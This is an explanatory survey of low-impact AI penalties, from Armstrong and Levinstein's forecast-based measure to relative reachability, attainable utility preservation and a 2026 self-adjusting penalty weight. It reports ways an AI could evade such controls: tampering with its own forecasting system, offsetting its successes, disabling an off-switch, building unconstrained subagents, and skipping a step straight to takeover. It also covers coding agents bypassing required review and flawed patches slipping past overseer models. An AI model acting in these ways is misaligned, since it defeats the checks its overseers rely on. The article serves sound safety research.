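### An AI that marks its own work

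Another weakness of R is that the AI calculates it with its own forecasting system. If the AI replaced this system with one that always gave the same forecast for X and ¬X, its penalty would be zero whatever it did.

Armstrong and Levinstein are only partly reassured by the natural defense, which is that an AI committed to low impact would judge the replacement with its present forecasts, see that its future self would act without restraint, and refuse. If the designers define the forecast as the output of a particular box, the AI can physically alter the box. If they define it abstractly, some of the forecasting may still happen elsewhere in the program, such as in the part that processes incoming data, and changing that part could change what R means. Armstrong and Levinstein also hold that any goal that isn't a utility function is unstable, because an agent with such a goal will try to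 change it. They left this for later papers.

### Turning the dial

Even if the penalty does restrain the AI, the designers still have to choose μ. The obvious method is to start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps, and that the next step might skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous.

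The width of the safe range depends on how the penalty for a normal factory run compares with the penalty for a takeover. The table again uses invented numbers. As in the earlier example, a normal factory run makes 990 paperclips and a takeover makes the maximum of 1,000. The takeover has an R of 1, and the R of the factory run varies.

| R of the factory run | The AI starts the factory when μ falls below | The AI prefers a takeover when μ falls below |
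|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99,000 | about 10 |
| 0.9 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 0.995 | never | 1,000 |

In the last row, the AI goes straight from doing nothing to taking over, no matter how slowly the designers lower μ. This happens whenever the takeover produces more clips per unit of penalty than the factory does.

Armstrong and Levinstein think the last row may be common. The fact that an AI did something could itself make the news and affect AI research, economic policy and even philosophy. If the AI can predict this, even a modest success has a large impact, and no value of μ is both safe and useful. In 2012, Armstrong set the problem aside by assuming that the designers could ignore the long-term social effects of success. He suggested they might commit to a million different low-impact experiments, so that no single one would matter much.

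Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, later worked out when lowering μ is safe. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of the reasonable plans, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility. Turner's theorem then guarantees that a reasonable plan becomes the best plan by the time μ falls to some value, and that no catastrophe becomes the best plan until μ has fallen to a third of that value. Designers who lower μ by a tenth at a time will therefore find the reasonable plan first, but dividing μ by ten each time could skip past it. The starting value has to be safe too, so Turner suggests allowing the AI about one paperclip's worth of impact at first and raising the allowance by the same amount each time.

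This answers the worry about a sudden jump only if the measure already gives catastrophes a much larger penalty than reasonable plans. Armstrong and Levinstein's R, as printed, doesn't guarantee that, because it can fall almost to zero during a takeover and can rise when a harmless success attracts publicity.

### Letting the useful part through

Armstrong and Levinstein get around the problem by exempting the effects people want, which are easier to specify than all the effects they don't want.

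The simplest exemption is for the AI's message, O. If the AI is off, another system sends a random message in its place, which has a tiny chance of being identical to the AI's. The penalty then compares P(V_w | X, O) with P(V_w | ¬X, O), the forecasts for a world where the AI wrote the message and one where the same message appeared by chance. People read the same message in both worlds, so the effects of reading it cancel out. The penalty still counts anything else the AI does, such as seizing a power station. But it doesn't limit how harmful the message can be, and the message could contain instructions for a machine that people shouldn't build. Armstrong and Levinstein call this an "unsafe output channel" and claim only that it confines the danger to the message.

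Another option is to exempt success from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector picks one if the AI is off. A year later, the operators announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. Without the AI, the probability of success is 1 in 1,000. The penalty compares only worlds in which the operators announce success, so the AI is free to raise that probability, but the result has to resemble a world in which somebody made a lucky pick. It would not if the AI wrecked the other 999 companies. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely a result that people could have reached by chance.

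Armstrong and Levinstein require that success without the AI not be too improbable, which rules out the most ambitious tasks. If the task were to cure every cancer and a random text generator replaced the AI, an announcement of success would most likely be a mistake or a hoax, and the AI would be trying to make its own world resemble that one. The penalty as described also doesn't cover what the AI does when it fails and nobody announces success.

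The last workaround splits a task between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it if someone supplies the right x- and y-coordinates. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because saving the planet is a huge change. So the designers ask Alice for x and have her penalty count only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses without the correct y, so giving the right x changes almost nothing, and Alice gives it. Bob's penalty likewise counts only worlds in which Alice is off, so he gives the right y, and the laser hits the asteroid.

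Alice can be certain that Bob is on and still act as if he were off, because the designers have arranged for her to care only about the worlds where he is off, as with the backup. This answers readers of Armstrong's earlier post on the idea, who objected that a clever AI would see through the trick. However, in those worlds the asteroid is about to hit, so she has no reason to avoid harm that would come later. One commenter imagined her running a Ponzi scheme to pay for more computing hardware, and selling it only to people who wouldn't ask for their money back before the impact.

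Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised another problem when Armstrong announced the paper in 2017. If people can write down a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe mathematical oracle can solve it and they don't need Alice and Bob. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, even a "correct x coordinate" could be dangerous, because it might affect the world in a way nobody intended.

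The trick also fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can move around and meet. Each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behavior to become undefined. They considered having Alice learn general rules, such as "don't take over the world", from the worlds where Bob is off and apply them when he is on. But the rule "do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if he is on" fits those worlds just as well, and they knew of no easy way to exclude such rules.

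## What did later impact measures keep and change?

After 2017, researchers mostly kept the basic equation, a task score minus a weighted penalty, and used it in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. This let them run experiments, which Armstrong and Levinstein had not done, although at first only in tiny simulated worlds.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two parts that designers can choose separately. The baseline is the state to compare with, and the deviation measure is the rule for how far the current state lies from it. With μ for the penalty weight, the agent's total reward at each step is

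r − μ · d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is the baseline state and d is the deviation measure.

In these terms, Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the switch-on signal fails, and their deviation measure is the largest difference in any cell's probability. Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of comparison an inaction baseline. The agents in their simulations are always on, so inaction means choosing a "do nothing" action at every step. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, credited Armstrong and Levinstein with the idea in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. She also pointed out that doing nothing is not so well defined in the real world. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline at least specifies a definite event, the failure of the signal.

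### Undoing the good work

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. But the world also changes by itself, and this baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent those changes, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. They give the example of a conveyor-belt restaurant where a dish of sushi is moving towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the world can never return to its starting state, so an agent whose only task is to cross the room may take the dish off the belt. An inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

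An inaction baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own success, a behavior called offsetting. In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, an AI cures cancer and then keeps the Earth's annual death statistics constant. If 60 million people would have died that year without the AI, and the cure saves 10 million of them, the AI can bring the total back to 60 million by killing 10 million other people.

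Billions of questions would put a heavy penalty on this massacre, since the victims and the causes of death would differ from the baseline. But the closest match to the baseline is a world where the original patients get their cancer back. If the AI has already collected its reward for the cure, asking more questions only strengthens its incentive to make the cancer return.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small version with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so the agent may keep receiving a penalty at every step while the vase is intact. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

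*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so putting it back would be a new change with its own penalty. Undoing the cancer patients' cure would be penalized in the same way.

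The new baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase has become part of the baseline. Both groups deal with this by having the agent simulate the future with and without the action, assuming that it does nothing afterwards. But doing nothing can also be a bad standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The measure compares outcomes with that crash, so it doesn't count spilling coffee in the car as a side effect.

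*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that the simulations don't fix. An agent has to leave the house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation includes the vase breaking. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove that penalty, and once the door is open, the broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. With the original inaction baseline, the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to protect it.

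Krakovna had preferred the stepwise baseline in the earlier paper, but told AXRP that this example had changed her mind. Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, and one that people want. She suggested that the task reward could prevent the bad kind of offsetting, for instance by rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. The host, Daniel Filan, replied that for a cancer cure, designers would have to specify all the good things that follow when people live longer. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and had no good answer.

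Yudkowsky's Arbital article considers exempting every consequence of the AI's success from the impact measure. This would allow patients to notice that they are well, but it would also allow a cure that replicates and consumes the biosphere. To allow only the first, the designers would have to specify which consequences are acceptable, and a general impact measure was supposed to make that unnecessary.

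### From the state of the world to the agent's options

The later researchers made larger changes to the deviation measure. Krakovna and Turner measure what the agent could still achieve in the world, rather than how different the world is, as Armstrong and Levinstein do.

The first step is to define how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

Reach(x; y) = the highest achievable expected value of γᴺ

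Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ = 1, Reach is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y from x. Slower routes count for less if γ is slightly below 1.

An obvious deviation measure is then 1 − Reach(s; s′), which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. It is large when the agent can't easily get back to the baseline. But it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. They propose relative reachability instead:

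d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

Suppose a world has three vases, each either intact or broken. It has eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while the vases are intact. If it permanently breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is intact, and the penalty with γ = 1 is 4/8, or 0.5. If it breaks all three, it loses seven states and the penalty is 0.875. This is an improvement on unreachability, but each broken vase still adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. In a world with a hundred vases, the first one broken adds 0.5 and the tenth adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with human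 feedback, which could help.

Turner and colleagues' version, attainable utility preservation, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then did its best on that goal, and let ∅ be doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximizes r − μ · Penalty/Scale, where Scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by it keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one goal for each state and no penalty for gains.

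Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses in what an agent can do later. An agent that avoids shutdown by hiding from its operators can do more later than one they switch off, so a rule that counted only losses would not penalize the hiding.

Researchers look at options because designers make mistakes. If they give a factory robot the wrong goal, they can correct the goal later, but only if the robot hasn't already wrecked the equipment. Turner and colleagues found that preserving the ability to pursue randomly generated goals tends to preserve the ability to pursue the right one. Krakovna's 2020 paper gives a similar reason. People may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, such as put flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase.

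This also changes what counts as a small effect. Switching on a lamp changes the answer to a question about brightness, but the agent can switch it off, so with γ = 1 the agent has lost nothing. A temporary harm to a bystander might count as equally small.

### What happened in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested their combinations in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. Besides the sushi and the vase, they used a room where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the desired behavior, and 0 means the undesired behavior.

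| Task | Desired behavior | Combinations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Reach the goal and leave the sushi on the belt | Relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase | Take the vase off the belt and leave it off | With the inaction baseline: nearly all versions with γ below 1, and relative reachability with γ = 1 if gains also counted |
| Box | Push the box where it can still move | Unreachability with every baseline |

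The "nearly" in the vase row refers to a version of attainable utility that counted only losses. It sometimes avoided offsetting, probably because its training had not converged. Relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline passed all three tests. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline and γ = 1 also passed all three when it counted only losses. It had no penalty to offset, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible.

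An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi task and 0.98 on the vase task, but 0 on the box task. The first two tasks therefore mainly test whether a penalty introduces bad behavior, and only the box task tests whether it prevents any. Krakovna and colleagues also picked the best of eight penalty weights for each case, using a score that was hidden from the agent and based on the designers' true preferences. Designers of a real system would have no such score, so these experiments don't address the difficulty of setting μ.

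Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests, including one where the agent could disable its off-switch. Their full method passed all five, and every variant they tried failed at least one. The variant with an inaction baseline put the rescued vase back on the belt, and the variant that counted only losses disabled the off-switch. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effects in the box room. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass too if it used the same baseline and also counted gains, so the tests are better evidence for those two choices than for auxiliary goals.

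Neither method was ready for use in larger worlds. Relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical beyond a gridworld. Attainable utility needs only a small set of goals, but someone has to choose them if random ones stop working.

### Questions about the world and questions about the agent

Naiff and Goel restate the twenty-billion-question measure in the same language. Each question becomes a feature φᵢ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and the list of all the numbers is a feature vector. Their example of a deviation measure is the expected size of the largest gap between the two vectors:

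D = E[maxᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)|]

This version doesn't need bins or cells, but the designers have to put features such as air pressure and share prices on a common scale. Otherwise the feature with the biggest numbers dominates the measure.

The order of the steps is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Levinstein compare two forecasts, while this formula compares two worlds and then averages the result. Suppose the AI does nothing, and thirty yes/no answers are like fair coin tosses in both worlds. The forecasts are identical, so the original R is zero. But two separate sets of thirty tosses will almost certainly differ in at least one toss, so D is close to 1. Naiff and Goel offer the formula only as an example, and a rule that compares the forecasts first would avoid the problem.

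Naiff and Goel write attainable utility in the same form, with each feature showing how well the agent could do on one of the auxiliary goals. Instead of the air pressure in Dhaka, a feature might be how well the agent could do task 17 from its current state. They call measures that use such features indexical, because the features' values depend on the agent.

Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's 2020 result that an agent can get around a limit on its own power by building a second agent, or subagent, and letting it act freely. The subagent may become very powerful while the original agent's abilities hardly change. This works only if the agent doesn't control the subagent and can build it without a large penalty, but Naiff and Goel consider these conditions easy to meet. Persuading a human to do the work could have the same effect. A penalty on losing abilities is harder to evade this way,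 because the original agent still loses abilities if the subagent gets in its way.

A measure of world states counts the subagent's actions like any others, so if the subagent dismantles Io, the answer about Io changes. This makes the older proposal more robust to subagents than its successors, provided that the baseline is a world where the AI never started and so never built one. With a stepwise baseline, the subagent's later actions become part of the default, and the agent is penalized for them only if it foresees them when it builds the subagent. A backup that would have started anyway can still hide an AI's impact.

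### Can a measure do without human values?

Switching from questions to options doesn't settle which changes matter. Naiff and Goel cite a 2021 example of Armstrong's in which an AI realizes that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass moved.

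The AI can predict this effect, so the defense against butterfly effects doesn't apply. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the designers could leave out questions about orbits in a billion years, but that choice would include a judgment that human lives matter more than orbits.

Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, and credited the point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. She mentioned another of Armstrong's examples, in which an agent might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but somebody might mind a lot if it is special. She thought designers could put such preferences into the features or into the weights on different options. She wasn't certain that this would be easier than teaching an AI human values in general, but a separate penalty might at least be easier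 for people to inspect.

Naiff and Goel are more hopeful. They argue that a measure needs to be accurate only for small impacts, since it just has to steer the AI away from large ones, and that it can safely overestimate impact. It can also use rough stand-ins for what people care about. For example, people may not care about the moon for its own sake, but if it disappeared, many things they do care about would change.

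Their other argument is that people agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, but not that it was good. Where people disagree about impact, the designers could use the highest estimate anyone gives. The argument is convincing for invasions, but less so for the bucket. With billions of people to consult, somebody will object to almost anything, so an AI that follows the highest estimate may do nothing.

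Even an imperfect measure could have a more modest use. Yudkowsky suggests on Arbital that it could list a plan's largest effects for the operators, who would then decide which ones to allow. The measure would need to catch every large effect, but it wouldn't have to tell good from bad.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

By 2026, researchers were trying related penalties on agents built from language models. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most earlier work on such agents looked for risky actions during evaluation, for instance by replacing real tools with simulated ones. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied coding agents that do one another favors without the required review, and included penalties among the possible remedies. On tasks designed as traps, 43.7% of the completed favors harmed a team outside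 the exchange, although a safe alternative always existed.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tackled the penalty weight. They keep the form of Turner's penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that score a proposed action. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for a cautious default. The system picks the action with the highest utility minus μ times the penalty, then observes whether the action caused harm and adjusts the weight:

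new μ = old μ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η is the step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, one harmful action raises μ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, so the rate settles near one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm approaches α or less, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided the default is harmless and a large enough μ always makes the system choose the default.

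They tested this on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, and about half the time the most thorough one contained a planted security flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The default was the least thorough patch.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
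|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rates are close to their targets, but at the 5% target the system gains only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the default from the unrestrained agent. This may be partly because the penalty counts any difference in score, so it also penalizes a patch that the overseers like much better than the default. The middle patch also never contained a planted flaw, so the test is better evidence that the weight adjusts correctly than that the overseers choose well.

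In the text game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. A 10% target cut the rate of avoidable ethical violations there from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed weight in a gridworld where the number of animals an agent might harm rises and falls with the seasons. At nearly the same rate of harm, about 23%, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. The fixed weight made the agent wait too long in winter, when there were few animals to harm.

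This improves on lowering μ by hand, but it learns from harm that has already happened. Somebody has to detect that harm, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings reliable reports are rare or come from another fallible judge. They also say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average. A planted flaw in one patch can raise the weight before the next patch, but if Armstrong and Levinstein's AI took over the world, nobody would be able to raise μ afterward.
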